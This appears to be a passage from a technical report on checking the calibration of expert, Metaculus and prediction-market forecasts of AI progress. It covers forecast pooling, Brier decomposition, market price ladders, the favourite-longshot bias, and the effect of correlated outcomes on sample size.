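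The split between uncertainty and disagreement also depends on the tails of the experts' distributions, which the experts never described. With the same quartiles, a logistic distribution has 1.24 times the variance of a normal distribution, and a Student t with three degrees of freedom has 2.33 times. If uncertainty made up 50% of the total with normal distributions, it would make up 55% with logistic distributions and 70% with the Student t. A Cauchy distribution has infinite variance. The problem is milder for percentages, which can't fall below 0 or rise above 100, than for quantities with no upper limit, such as investment in AI. Murphy and colleagues warn that their results may be less reliable in the tails, and they also report the spread of the experts' medians, which doesn't depend on the fitted curves.

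Taken at face value, the 49 to 51 split implies that the experts' distributions are too narrow on average, whatever the outcomes turn out to be. The average squared error of individual forecasters is always at least as large as their disagreement. If the experts judged their own uncertainty correctly, their variances would match their squared errors on average, so within-forecaster uncertainty would also be at least as large as disagreement. On LEAP it is slightly smaller. The distributions would be only a little too narrow if the average forecast turned out exactly right on every question, and any error in the average forecast would widen the gap.

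The work-hours forecast for 2030 narrowly passes this test. Of the total variance, 53% is within forecasters and 47% is between them. If the experts were calibrated, the expected squared error of their average forecast would be only 6% of the total variance (53% minus 47%). Their average forecast would then typically be off by about 5 percentage points, five years ahead, even though economists could only place the 2024 value between 1.6% and 6.6%. It is more plausible that many of the experts are overconfident than that their average forecast is this accurate.

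This evidence is only suggestive. Heavier tails would raise the experts' variances and could remove the conflict. A few people who gave extreme answers or misread a question could account for much of the disagreement, in which case the typical expert might be well calibrated. Averaging shares across questions is also only a rough substitute for comparing variances with squared errors on each question. Still, the test is unusual because it can raise doubts today about forecasts for 2030 or 2040.

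### What averaging does to calibration

If every forecaster in a group is calibrated, the linear pool of their distributions is miscalibrated unless they all give the same distribution. Hora showed this in 2004, and in 2010 Ranjan and Gneiting proved a similar result for event probabilities. Murphy and colleagues cite the 2010 result as a reason not to treat their pool as the most accurate forecast available.

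Suppose a benchmark score will be the sum of 60%, the effect of a new training method, the effect of a larger model, and luck. The last three are independent and follow bell curves centered on zero, with standard deviations of 6, 6, and 8 points. One forecaster knows the method's effect and the other knows the model's. Each forecaster's remaining error comes from luck and the effect they don't know, which have a combined variance of 36 + 64 = 100, so each correctly states a standard deviation of 10 points and is calibrated.

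The average of the forecasts includes half of each forecaster's private knowledge. Its error has a variance of 9 + 9 + 64 = 82, which is smaller than either forecaster's. But disagreement adds 18, on average, to the pool's variance, bringing it to 118. The pool's distribution is better centered than either forecaster's, but it is also wider when it should be narrower. Its 80% intervals contain about 87% of outcomes, and its PIT histogram would have a hump in the middle.

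Knüppel and Krüger (2021), in *Forecast Uncertainty, Disagreement, and the Linear Pool*, prove that if the individual variances are correct on average, the pool's variance exceeds the expected squared error of its mean by twice the expected disagreement. In the example, the gap is 118 − 82 = 36, which is twice the disagreement of 18. They also show that under fairly strict conditions, including bell curves and the best possible weights, the amount of disagreement on a question doesn't help predict the size of the average forecast's error, so it only adds noise to the pool's variance.

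The extra width from pooling helps if the forecasters are overconfident. If the two forecasters state a standard deviation of 8 points instead of 10, their 80% intervals contain only 69% of outcomes. The pool's average variance is then 64 + 18 = 82, which equals the squared error of its mean, and its 80% intervals contain about 79% of outcomes. The extra width may also explain the underconfidence that Diebold and colleagues found in averaged inflation forecasts. A well-calibrated pool doesn't show that its members are calibrated, because their disagreement may offset their overconfidence.

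Lahiri and colleagues argue that a policymaker should count disagreement as part of the uncertainty of a combined forecast. This seems to be the opposite view, but they add disagreement to the squared errors that the average forecast has made. In the example this gives 82 + 18 = 100, the uncertainty of a forecaster picked at random. The linear pool instead adds disagreement to the individual variances, which already include each person's individual errors, so it counts those errors twice.

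They also criticize the Federal Reserve's method, which averages the root mean squared errors of several forecasters. If one forecaster's typical error is 5 points and another's is 15, the Federal Reserve's figure is 10, but the typical error of a forecaster picked at random from the two is √((25 + 225)/2), or 11.2. The two figures are equal only when all the forecasters are equally accurate.

Despite its excess width, the linear pool has a guarantee that many other methods lack. Krüger shows that its CRPS equals the average CRPS of its members minus a measure of how much their distributions differ:

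CRPS(pool) = average CRPS − (1/n) Σ ∫ (Fᵢ(x) − F̄(x))² dx

where F̄ is the average of the members' cumulative distributions Fᵢ. The last term can't be negative, so the pool never does worse than its average member. The same disagreement that makes the pool look less certain before the outcome improves its score afterwards.

### Medians, pools and recalibrated pools

Most headlines about AI surveys report the median of forecasters' 25th percentiles, the median of their medians and the median of their 75th percentiles, rather than the linear pool or any individual's forecast. For work hours in 2030, these are 9, 18 and 28%. The middle half of the pool runs from 7.3 to 34.6%, which is over 40% wider than the range from 9 to 28%. For the share of new drug sales in 2040 from AI-discovered drugs, the medians of the 25th and 75th percentiles are 10 and 43%, while the pool's 25th and 75th percentiles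 are 8.4 and 53.8%.

If 32% of work hours involve AI in 2030, the outcome will fall inside the middle half of the pooled distribution but outside the range in the headlines. So anyone who claims that "the experts" were or were not calibrated has to specify how their answers were combined.

Taking medians or averages of quantiles gives a narrower distribution than the linear pool because it mostly ignores how far apart the forecasters are. If two people forecast benchmark scores of exactly 50% and 70%, averaging their quantiles gives a forecast of 60%, while the linear pool gives each of their numbers a 50% chance. If the score is 60%, between the two forecasts, the averaged quantiles do better, with a perfect CRPS of 0 compared with 5 for the pool. If the score is 90%, above both forecasts, the pool does better, with a CRPS of 25 compared with 30.

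The methods compare as follows in the example with the training method and the larger model. The percentages are the shares of outcomes that fall inside the 80% intervals.

| Forecast | Members calibrated | Members overconfident |
|---|---|---|
| One member | 80% | 69% |
| Averaged quantiles | 84% | 74% |
| Linear pool | 87% | 79% |

Even averaging the quantiles of two calibrated forecasters gives a distribution that is a little too wide, because their errors partly cancel out. The best method depends on how overconfident the forecasters are, which can't be determined from their forecasts.

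A recalibrated pool adjusts the width of the combined forecast to fit past outcomes. One version multiplies every member's standard deviation by the same number before averaging. Another passes the pool's cumulative probabilities through the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution. With both beta parameters set to 2, for example, a cumulative probability of 0.9 becomes 0.972, so the probability of an outcome above that point falls from 10% to 2.8%. Setting both parameters below 1 makes the tails fatter.

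Knüppel and Krüger propose a simpler correction that requires no estimation. Their centered pool shifts each member's distribution so its mean equals the group's average, then averages the distributions. This removes the disagreement term from the combined variance and leaves the average of the individual variances. They compared the methods on US inflation from 1976 to 2018, combining two forecasting models with equal weights. The table shows average log scores, where lower is better.

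| Method | One quarter ahead | Five quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 1.391 | 1.669 |
| Centered pool | 1.396 | 1.656 |
| Linear pool, adjusted spread | 1.399 | 1.650 |
| Linear pool, beta transformation | 1.411 | 1.660 |
| Centered pool, adjusted spread | 1.406 | 1.641 |

The linear pool did best at the short horizon, although its lead over the centered pool could easily have been due to chance. At the longer horizon, the centered pool was significantly better. Estimating a correction from past data added little to simply removing the disagreement, even with four decades of quarterly outcomes. Both models' variances were also too large, which favors any method that narrows the pool. AI experts may well give distributions that are too narrow, in which case centering would remove width that the pool needs.

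### Extremising on Metaculus

Forecasting platforms often extremise their aggregates, which means pushing the combined forecast toward greater confidence. In the benchmark example, the average forecast gives each person's information only half its weight. If the method and the model each add 6 points, each forecaster says 66%, and so does the average, but someone who knew both facts would say 72% and could state a standard deviation of 8 points. Extremising is meant to correct this underweighting. It works when forecasters have different information, but does harm when they have all read the same news, because the average then already reflects what they know.

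Metaculus compared its plain community forecast, a time-weighted median, with its weighted and extremised version on 88 AI questions with numeric or date answers. It rescaled each question's range of possible answers to run from 0 to 1, so a forecast with a CRPS of 0.1 is about as good as a single-number forecast that misses by a tenth of the range.

| Forecast | CRPS (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) |
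|---|---|---|
| Plain community forecast | 0.096 | 0.969 |
| Weighted and extremised forecast | 0.103 | 0.842 |
| Flat distribution | 0.172 | 0 |

Both aggregates were far better than a flat distribution. Metaculus used a simulation to estimate the probability of doing as badly as the flat forecast by bad luck, and found it was below 0.1%. Metaculus did not report a similar test comparing the two aggregates. The extremised version's CRPS was 7% worse, but chance could explain part of that gap because there were 88 questions and their outcomes were related.

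The log score strengthens the case that the extremised forecasts were too narrow. The CRPS can't exceed 1 on this scale, so when a forecast misses badly, making it narrower raises its CRPS only slightly. The log score has no such limit, which fits the Metaculus analyst's view that overconfidence caused most of the gap.

Excess narrowness is probably only part of the explanation. If forecasts follow bell curves and are already about a fifth too narrow, making them another 13% narrower worsens the expected log score by about 0.13, which matches the observed gap, but worsens the CRPS by less than 2%. The CRPS actually worsened by 7%, which suggests that the weighting also moved some forecasts in the wrong direction. That would fit the language modeling question in the Metaculus tournament on which the forecasters with the best records seem to have been the most confidently wrong.

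Prieto also used the weighted and extremised forecasts for the 69 questions. Their 80% intervals contained 68% of outcomes. If the only error had been in their width, the intervals should have been about 29% wider, but much of the shortfall in coverage came from biases in opposite directions. Even without such biases, 69 independent outcomes would determine the right width only to within about 17% either way. With seven outcomes, as in the AI Digest survey, the margin would be about 50%, too large to tell whether its forecasts needed extremising or the reverse.

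## Yes-or-no questions and prediction market prices

The weighted and extremised Metaculus forecast did better than the plain one on yes-or-no questions about AI, but worse on numeric ones. Because a yes-or-no forecast has no interval to check, analysts group similar forecasts and count how often the events in each group happened. The same method works for prediction market prices, and analysts can also derive a whole distribution from several prices on one quantity.

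### Reliability diagrams and the parts of the Brier score

A reliability diagram has one point for each group of forecasts, with the stated probability on the horizontal axis and the share of events that happened on the vertical axis. A calibrated forecaster's points lie near the diagonal. An overconfident forecaster gives probabilities too close to 0 or 100%, so the points form a line flatter than the diagonal. An underconfident forecaster's line is steeper. If every point is below the diagonal, the forecaster's probabilities are too high at every level.

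Suppose someone answers 40 questions using only three probabilities.

| Stated probability | Questions | Events that happened | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| 50% | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| 90% | 10 | 7 | 70% |

The points are too flat, which suggests overconfidence. The average Brier score is 0.21. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split this score into three parts:

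Brier = (1/N) Σ nₖ(pₖ − oₖ)² − (1/N) Σ nₖ(oₖ − ō)² + ō(1 − ō)

Here nₖ is the number of questions in group k, pₖ is the stated probability, oₖ is the share of events in the group that happened, and ō is the share across all N questions. The first part measures miscalibration and is 0.015 in the example. The middle part is 0.045. Murphy called it resolution, meaning how well the forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones, which is unrelated to a question resolving. The last part is the uncertainty from the base rate. It is 0.24 because 40% of the events happened, and it equals the score of someone who always answers 40%.

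This forecaster gained 0.045 by telling the questions apart and lost 0.015 by giving the groups the wrong probabilities. Restating the three probabilities as 20, 50 and 70% would have improved the score to 0.195. A forecaster who always gives the base rate is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution.

With few questions, chance alone creates some apparent miscalibration. For a calibrated forecaster, the first part of the formula averages (1/N) Σ pₖ(1 − pₖ), which is 0.011 in the example, so most of the 0.015 could be luck. The formula is exact only if all the forecasts in a group are the same, so grouping 61% with 68% leaves a small remainder.

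### Metaculus's 64 yes-or-no questions

Metaculus graded its forecasts on 64 resolved yes-or-no questions about AI, to which 2,052 users had contributed. The plain community forecast had a Brier score of 0.207 and the weighted, extremised version 0.182. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, and choosing probabilities at random scores 0.33 on average. Metaculus published these results partly to answer a claim, based on a score of 0.237 from a small subset of the questions, that its AI forecasts were "near chance".

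A score of 0.25 is easy to beat. If about 30% of the events happened, as is usual on Metaculus, always answering 30% would have scored 0.21. The community's 0.207 would be only slightly better than that, and 0.182 would be clearly better. On Dillon's overlapping set of 41 questions, where 11 events happened, always answering 27% would have scored 0.196, slightly better than the community's 0.203, though nobody knew that share in advance.

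A score of 0.207 is also compatible with good calibration. A calibrated forecaster expects a worse score on any question where the right probability is between about 30 and 70%. Metaculus simulated outcomes in which each event happened with the community's average probability for it. The community's forecasts were calibrated by construction in this simulation, but they still scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time.

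The simulation can't detect every kind of miscalibration, however. If a forecaster states p and such events really happen with probability q, the expected Brier score differs from what a calibrated forecaster would expect by

(q − p)(1 − 2p)

Suppose a forecaster overestimates every probability by 10 percentage points. Their score is 0.02 worse than they expect when they say 60% and the true probability is 50%, and 0.02 better when they say 40% and the true probability is 30%. With equal numbers of each, these differences cancel, and the forecaster passes the test despite getting every probability wrong. This is why Dillon's community could score almost exactly as expected even though fewer events happened than its forecasts implied.

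Metaculus also drew a reliability diagram, which groups questions by forecast probability and plots the share in each group that resolved yes. About half of the 50% confidence intervals around those shares crossed the diagonal, as expected if the forecasts were calibrated. But if 64 questions are spread over ten groups, each group has about six, and an observed share near 75% has a standard error of 18 points. Metaculus concluded only that it lacked the data to reject calibration.

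The extremised version scored better, which suggests that the plain forecast may have been too cautious on yes-or-no questions. But the extremised version also gave extra weight to people with good records, which could explain the better score. Only testing each change separately would show which one helped.

### From a ladder of prices to a distribution

Prediction markets usually ask about a quantity through several yes-or-no contracts with rising thresholds, such as "above 60%?" and "above 70%?". Traders call this a ladder. If the price of each contract is a probability, the chance that the outcome Y falls between two thresholds is the difference between their prices:

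P(a ≤ Y < b) = price(a) − price(b)

Kalshi, a regulated US exchange for event contracts, listed a series of contracts on whether any AI model would reach various scores on the Arena leaderboard before July 1, 2026. The leaderboard ranks models by having people choose between two models' answers, and a model with a 25-point lead wins about 54% of such comparisons. PredictMarketCap, a site that tracks market prices, recorded the contract prices on March 28. A model had reached 1500 two days earlier, so the contract for that score is treated as certain in the table, although its price was still 99%.

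| Threshold | Price | Range that starts there | Implied probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1500 | reached | 1500 to 1524 | 38% |
| 1525 | 62% | 1525 to 1549 | 37% |
| 1550 | 25% | 1550 to 1574 | 9% |
| 1575 | 16% | 1575 to 1599 | 7% |
| 1600 | 9% | 1600 or more | 9% |

The ladder is like a survey in which respondents give probabilities for fixed values instead of values for fixed probabilities. Its median is about 1533, assuming probability is spread evenly within each range. If the best score had been exactly 1550, the PIT would have been about 0.75, because market prices implied a 75% chance of a lower score.

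A later snapshot in Prediction Hunt's *AI capability growth before July?* shows the 1525 contract at about 10%, so by then traders thought the record would probably finish below 1525. If it does, the PIT of the March forecast lies between 0 and 0.38. Assuming an even spread within that range would give a more precise but misleading number, because much of the 38% was probably the chance that the record already set by March would stand. The same problem produced the false zeros in the Metaculus tournament.

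The analyst can avoid guessing by grading the prices directly. The CRPS adds up Brier scores over all thresholds, so adding up the contracts' Brier scores and multiplying by the 25 points between thresholds gives an approximate CRPS. If the record finished below 1525, the four prices in the table would give 25 × (0.62² + 0.25² + 0.16² + 0.09²), or about 12 Arena points.

### Where the conversion breaks down

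An earlier ladder on the same leaderboard has resolved, but it is almost useless for a PIT test. Robinhood's *AI capability growth this year?* quoted 12 cents for a score of at least 1500 before January 1, 2026, 3 cents for 1550 and 2 cents for 1600. After the deadline, Robinhood had all three at 1 cent, so no model had reached 1500. The market had put 88% of its probability below 1500, so the PIT could be anything from 0 to 0.88. The ladder for Google's Gemini 3 on FrontierMath ended the same way. Accrue, another site that lists markets, shows contracts at 40, 50, 60 and 70%, about $2 million in total trading, and a final price of zero on all four. The score was therefore below 40%, but the prices don't show how the market had divided its probability below that point.

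These outcomes also don't show that traders expected too much progress. Exchanges tend to set thresholds above the current record, so when progress is modest, every contract on a ladder resolves "no" together. Counting those contracts as three or four separate correct forecasts would repeat the mistake of counting hundreds of survey respondents as hundreds of outcomes.

Subtracting one price from another also magnifies small errors. A market has one price for buyers (the ask) and a lower one for sellers (the bid), and the probability could be anywhere between them. In the later Kalshi snapshot, the 1550 contract had a bid of 3 cents and an ask of 5, and the 1575 contract had a bid of 1 and an ask of 2. The chance of a score from 1550 to 1574 could therefore be anywhere from 1 to 4%. The contracts for 1575 and 1700 had identical prices, probably because both were at Kalshi's 1-cent minimum.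 The match is therefore weak evidence that any model that reached 1575 would also reach 1700.

Thin trading makes such oddities more common, since traders earn little by correcting a price when few others are trading. When the latest trades on two contracts happened hours apart, the contract with the higher threshold can even have the higher price, which implies a negative probability for the range between the two thresholds. The whole ladder had attracted $136,000, which is not unusually low for a specialized market. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* counts 2,821 contracts that track risks such as wars and bank failures, and their median trading volume is $82,000.

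Some markets sell contracts on ranges directly, which avoids the subtraction, but their buying and selling prices can imply different probabilities. Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* divides the possible valuations into seven ranges. Buying "yes" in all seven costs 111.5 cents and pays at most a dollar. The prices at which someone could sell "yes", calculated from the cost of buying "no", add up to only 87.1 cents. The midpoints add up to 99.3 cents, so dividing each midpoint by that total gives a sensible distribution. The choice between buying prices, selling prices and midpoints matters most for the unlikely ranges. For a valuation of $2 to $2.25 trillion, the buying price is 11.1 cents and the selling price is 3.2 cents.

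Prices can also add up to less than a dollar because the list of answers is incomplete. Kalshi has nine contracts on which company's model will lead the coding section of LiveBench, a set of regularly updated tests, on December 31, 2026. If an unlisted company leads, all nine pay nothing. An eight-member panel gave this a 9.5% chance, according to 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026), a news report from late August. If the panel was right, the nine prices should have added up to about 90 cents, and dividing each price by the total would have overstated every company's chance. The panel also gave Anthropic a 35% chance, while traders were bidding nearly 60 cents for its contract. Companies have no natural order, so this question has no PIT, and its outcome will add one point to a reliability diagram.

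### Why small prices can be too high

Bets on unlikely outcomes have historically lost more money than bets on likely ones, a pattern known as the favourite-longshot bias. This may be because some traders overestimate small chances or enjoy the prospect of a large win. But a market can overprice unlikely outcomes even when its traders judge their chances correctly.

One reason is that correcting a small price ties up a lot of money. Someone who thinks a 5-cent contract is worth 1 cent can buy "no" for 95 cents, but then has to wait for the deadline to collect a dollar. If r is the yearly interest available elsewhere, T the number of years to wait and q the true probability, traders who care only about expected profit have no reason to move the price while

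q / (1 + r)ᵀ ≤ price ≤ 1 − (1 − q) / (1 + r)ᵀ

At 4% interest, a contract on an event with a 1% chance can stay as high as 2 cents with three months left, 5 cents with one year, 12 cents with three years and 19 cents with five. A contract on an event with a 99% chance can trade at 88 cents with three years left. Prices of contracts on distant AI milestones could therefore look like substantial probabilities even when traders consider the events nearly impossible. The possible gap between price and probability is smaller if a platform pays interest on money held in contracts.

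Fees widen the range further. A seller can make at most 2 cents on a 2-cent contract, so a half-cent fee takes a quarter of the profit even if the event never happens.

Prices can also differ from what traders believe on average. In 2006, the economist Charles Manski analyzed a theoretical market in which traders with equal budgets each bet everything on the side they think is underpriced. Both sides must buy the same number of contracts, so the price has to equal the share of traders who think the event is more likely than the price implies. At a price of 10 cents, 10% of traders believe the chance is above 10%, and the rest believe it is lower. The average belief across all traders could be as low as 1% or as high as 19%.

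How much each explanation contributes is still unclear. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) analyzed 588 million trades on Polymarket and found that buyers of cheap contracts lost money even in markets without reported fees. Losses were no smaller in groups of contracts where sellers could use the same money to back several positions, so the cost of tying up money is probably not the whole explanation. Experienced traders also lost money on cheap contracts.

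### Market calibration by category

We found no study that tests the calibration of AI contracts alone. The closest category is Polymarket's technology category, which includes its AI contracts. In the data that Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe used, this category has about 4,300 contracts across about 1,000 events. With each contract weighted equally, purchases below 10 cents lost 21% on average, and purchases at 90 cents or more gained 0.8%. When purchases were weighted by the money spent, those below 10 cents lost 19%, with a 95% confidence interval from a 42% loss to a 4% gain.

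A loss of 19% on the pooled purchases means cheap contracts paid out about a fifth less often than their prices implied, so a typical 5-cent contract would have about a 4% chance of paying out. This error is much smaller than the interest calculation allows for long contracts, perhaps because most purchases are in markets that resolve fairly soon. The data end in March 2026 and include only resolved markets, so distant AI milestones are missing.

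Across all of Polymarket, cheap contracts lost 6.3% when Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe weighted each contract equally, but gained 4.1% when they first grouped related contracts by event. In the weather category, cheap contracts lost 25% by one method and gained 25% by another. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) notes that combining different price ranges and horizons can conceal opposite errors, as pooling did in the Metaculus tournament.

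Average returns can be negative even when prices understate the probabilities on average. With equal weight for each contract, cheap Polymarket contracts won 0.24 percentage points more often than their prices implied, but their average return was negative. Overpricing by half a percentage point causes a 50% loss on a 1-cent contract but only a 6% loss on an 8-cent contract, so average returns depend heavily on the cheapest contracts. Both errors count equally in a reliability diagram.

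Returns on Kalshi showed the same bias. *Makers and Takers* (Whelan, 2025) examined over 300,000 contracts and found that cheap ones won far too rarely for buyers to break even, while expensive ones gave small profits. Prices became more accurate as markets approached their close. *Event contract data used as probability gauge, Kalshi study finds* (Srinivasan, 2026) reports the same improvement in a study of 2.24 million resolved markets.

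Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, measured how calibration changes with the horizon, using 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket. The method fits a line to the logarithm of the odds:

ln(q / (1 − q)) = a + b ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the price and q the actual frequency. If a is zero, a slope b above 1 means that prices are too close to 50%, and a slope below 1 means that they are too extreme. On Kalshi the average slope was 0.99 in the last hour before a market closed and 1.32 more than a month before. This is what the interest calculation predicts, although other biases could produce the same pattern.

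Applying a slope of 1.32 to the Arena ladder from March would cut the chance of a score of 1600 or more from 9% to 4.5%. But none of Le's six categories on Kalshi covers AI, and their slopes for prices more than a month ahead ranged from 0.96 for entertainment to 1.74 for sports. With those slopes, the 9% price could correspond to a probability anywhere from about 2% to 10%. Le also estimates that roughly half of the variation in slopes is noise. The analysis leaves out prices below 5 cents, so it doesn't cover the far tails.

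The best direct comparison between prediction markets and economists' forecasts is for interest rates. Bloomberg's *Kalshi Fed Forecasts Are as Good as Wall Street’s, Study Says* (2026) reports that Kalshi's forecasts of Federal Reserve decisions were about as good as professionals', and better on one unusually large cut. Those decisions recur several times a year under the same rules, so traders get far more practice forecasting them than they get with a new AI benchmark.

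On Manifold, where people trade mostly with play money, prices have tended to be too high in general. *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* found that prices overstated the chance of "yes" by about 8 percentage points early in a market's life, 6 points halfway through and 1 point near the end. The early error is in the same direction as the one Dillon found for AI questions on Metaculus, so forecasters' tendency to overestimate the chance of "yes" may not have been specific to AI.

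AI markets alone are unlikely to show how accurate their lowest prices are. Data from Polymarket's technology category suggest that events priced at 5% happen 4% of the time. A tail test would need about 2,700 independent questions to detect an error of that size.

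## How much a few dozen related questions can show

Most of the p-values and question counts so far assume independent outcomes, but AI outcomes share causes. A much better model can set records on ten benchmarks in the same week, so ten forecasts that turn out too low may reflect one surprise. Allowing for shared causes weakens most results from the Metaculus tournament, some of them a lot.

### Effective sample size

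Suppose that n questions come in clusters of m. Each forecast error has variance σ², and any two errors in the same cluster have correlation ρ. The errors in a cluster add up to a total with variance mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ², so the average error over all n questions has variance

(σ² / n) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With independent questions the variance would be σ²/n. For estimating the average error, the related questions are therefore worth only

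effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Ten benchmark questions with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.8. If all the questions belong to one cluster, the effective number can't exceed 1/ρ, so with a correlation of 0.3, a thousand questions about AI in 2025 would be worth 3.3.

The same formula applies to averaging forecasters. Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, estimated correlations of 0.80 to 0.84 between US economists' errors in forecasting growth, and 0.58 to 0.65 for inflation. Averaging the forecasts of five to ten representative economists therefore gives most of the possible benefit.

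In the tournament, the clearest clusters are series, meaning one quantity forecast for one or more dates.

| Category | Questions | Distinct series |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 32 | 13 |
| Paper counts | 17 | 6 |
| Computing | 10 | 5 |
| Economic | 10 | 6 |
| Total | 69 | 30 |

Longer series contain more of the questions, so the average question belongs to a series of about 2.5 questions. In Prieto's data, PITs from the same series have a correlation of about 0.63. The effective number of questions is therefore 69 / (1 + 1.5 × 0.63), or about 35.

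The effective number of independent questions depends on what the analyst measures. Misses of the 80% interval have a correlation of only 0.23 within a series, so for testing interval coverage, the 69 questions are equivalent to about 51 independent ones. Using this smaller number raises the coverage test's p-value from 0.02 to about 0.05, even with the three boundary cases included.

Some questions in a series are nearly the same question. The best score on SQuAD2.0, a reading test, was 90.94 on all three dates in the tournament. That one score gave PITs of 88, 35 and 11%, because forecasters expected more progress by the later dates. The counts of papers also overlap, since five of the six months in the first counting period are also in the second, and eleven of the twelve months in the second are also in the third.

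Questions from different series are related too. If we treat the four categories as clusters, PITs in the same category have a correlation of about 0.39, and the 69 questions carry only as much information as seven or eight independent ones. This estimate is rough because it comes from four category averages. It also can't separate a lasting bias within a category from a shared surprise, since both produce the same correlation.

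### A calibrated forecaster in a fast period

A one-factor model shows what shared surprises do to a PIT histogram. Each question's PIT is

U = Φ(√ρ · Z + √(1 − ρ) · ε)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution of a standard bell curve. Z is a shock that all the questions share, such as unexpectedly fast progress in AI as a whole, and ε is a separate shock for each question. Both follow standard bell curves. The expression in brackets does too, so U is uniform and every forecast is calibrated. But Z takes only one value in each period, and within that period the histogram can look terrible. The table uses a correlation of 0.3.

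| Period | Lowest tenth | Middle 80% | Top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (Z = −1.5) | 29% | 70% | 1% |
| Ordinary (Z = 0) | 6% | 87% | 6% |
| Fast (Z = 1.5) | 1% | 70% | 29% |

The three columns average 10%, 80% and 10% over many periods. In the tournament, 25% of benchmark outcomes landed in the top tenth. Excluding the three boundary cases, 28% landed in the top tenth and none in the lowest tenth. A calibrated forecaster would produce almost exactly this pattern in a fast period, and the chance of a period at least that fast (Z of 1.5 or more) is 7%.

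Banks have the same problem when they check forecasts of default rates, since a recession can cause many borrowers to default at once. *A traffic lights approach to PD validation* (Tasche, 2003) uses the same kind of model to calculate how many defaults in one year should count against a forecast. If a bank forecasts a 1% default rate on 1,000 loans, a test at the 5% level that assumes independence rejects the forecast at 15 defaults. The threshold rises to 24 with a correlation of 0.05 and to about 40 with a correlation of 0.2.

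For the 32 benchmark questions, a similar test that assumes independence rejects calibration if 7 or more outcomes land in the top tenth. With a correlation of 0.3, the threshold rises to 12. Eight outcomes landed there, and the probability of 8 or more is about 1% under independence and 12% under the one-factor model.

The model depends on the correlation between surprises, meaning how much benchmarks tend to beat their forecasts together, and this correlation is uncertain. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) compared the scores of 96 configurations of AI models on twelve benchmarks and found an average correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks. The correlation between surprises is probably lower, because part of the 0.79 arises from newer models doing better on everything, which forecasters already expect. Release date alone explained half the variation in the main factor behind the scores.

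### Why one period isn't enough

Without the boundary cases, the normal scores of the benchmark questions have a mean of 0.65 and a standard deviation of about 0.8. At least three explanations fit these numbers. The forecasts may have been calibrated, with a correlation of 0.36 between questions and a shared shock of about 1.1, a size that one period in seven would exceed. They may have been half as wide as they should have been, with a correlation of 0.84 and a shared shock of only 0.35. Or forecasters may habitually expect too little progress on benchmarks, with no shared shock.

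The second explanation can hold even if the outcomes in one period fall in only one tail. When a shared shock causes most of the error, it moves all the outcomes in a period in the same direction, so forecasts that are too narrow produce outcomes in both tails only over several periods. The scatter within one period is therefore little evidence of whether the forecasts were wide enough.

Results from later periods can help distinguish these explanations. If the forecasts are calibrated, the average normal score should usually be within about 0.6 of zero. If they are half as wide as they should be, the average should swing by about 1.8 in either direction. If forecasters habitually expect too little progress, it should be near 0.65 again. A repeated result would also make luck less plausible, since the chance of a shock of 1.5 or more in each of two independent periods is 0.4%, and in each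 of three it's 0.03%.

Adding more questions to each period helps little. If forecasts are too low by 0.65 of a standard deviation and the correlation is 0.3, an analyst with 10 questions per period needs about seven independent periods for an 80% chance of detecting the bias at the 5% level. With 30 questions per period, the analyst still needs six.

The tournament's three outcome dates don't count as three separate periods. Metaculus closed the last benchmark questions in mid-April 2021, two months before the first benchmark results were due, so forecasters couldn't use the June 2021 results to improve their forecasts for 2023. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) recommends testing forecasters over several separate periods and varying both the forecast dates and the outcome dates, because otherwise the same unforeseen event can affect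 every period.

They also warn against picking the best forecaster from a single period. If an election is a toss-up, a forecaster who is certain that one side will win, and answers every related question accordingly, has an even chance of looking brilliant. Similarly, the forecaster who scores best in a year of fast AI progress may just be the most optimistic one.

Prieto found no evidence of bias in the 11 numeric questions that resolved from one earlier set, which Metaculus ran in late 2019 and early 2020. Taken alone, this is slight evidence that forecasters don't habitually expect too little progress. But the later tournament also showed no overall bias, and bias appeared only when Prieto divided its questions by category, which can't be done usefully with just 11 questions.

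### What economists do about overlapping forecasts

Economists face a milder version of the problem whenever they forecast more than one period ahead. In *Evaluating the calibration of multi-step-ahead density forecasts using raw moments*, Knüppel (working paper 2011, journal article 2015) gives the example of forecasting July's inflation in January and August's in February. If July's inflation is much higher than expected, August's probably will be too, because most of what caused the surprise happened after both forecasts were made. Even perfect forecasts therefore have correlated PITs. When perfect forecasts are made h months ahead, only PITs at least h months apart are independent.

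One remedy is the block bootstrap. The analyst draws blocks of consecutive outcomes at random from the record, joins them into an artificial record of the same length, and repeats this thousands of times. Drawing whole blocks preserves the correlation between neighboring outcomes, so the artificial records show how much a test statistic varies by chance. Corradi and Swanson use this method for tests like the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. Knüppel says few people use it because it is so laborious.

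Another common approach is to use the Berkowitz test without requiring successive scores to be uncorrelated. But this version still assumes a particular pattern of correlation, which scores from perfect forecasts several periods ahead usually don't follow, so its p-values can be wrong even in very large samples.

Knüppel's own test rescales each PIT to y = √12 (u − ½), which has mean 0 and variance 1 if the forecast is calibrated. In its simplest form, the test uses only the average ȳ over T forecasts:

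statistic = T ȳ² / (long-run variance of y)

The long-run variance is the ordinary variance plus twice the sum of the covariances between each value and later ones. The analyst compares the test statistic with a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. Larger samples also allow checks of the averages of y², y³ and y⁴, but Knüppel suggests using only the mean in very small ones. Even good tests can have little power when the correlation is strong. In a simulation with 50 outcomes and a correlation of 0.9 between neighbors, the most powerful test had only an 11% chance of detecting forecasts that were off by half a standard deviation.

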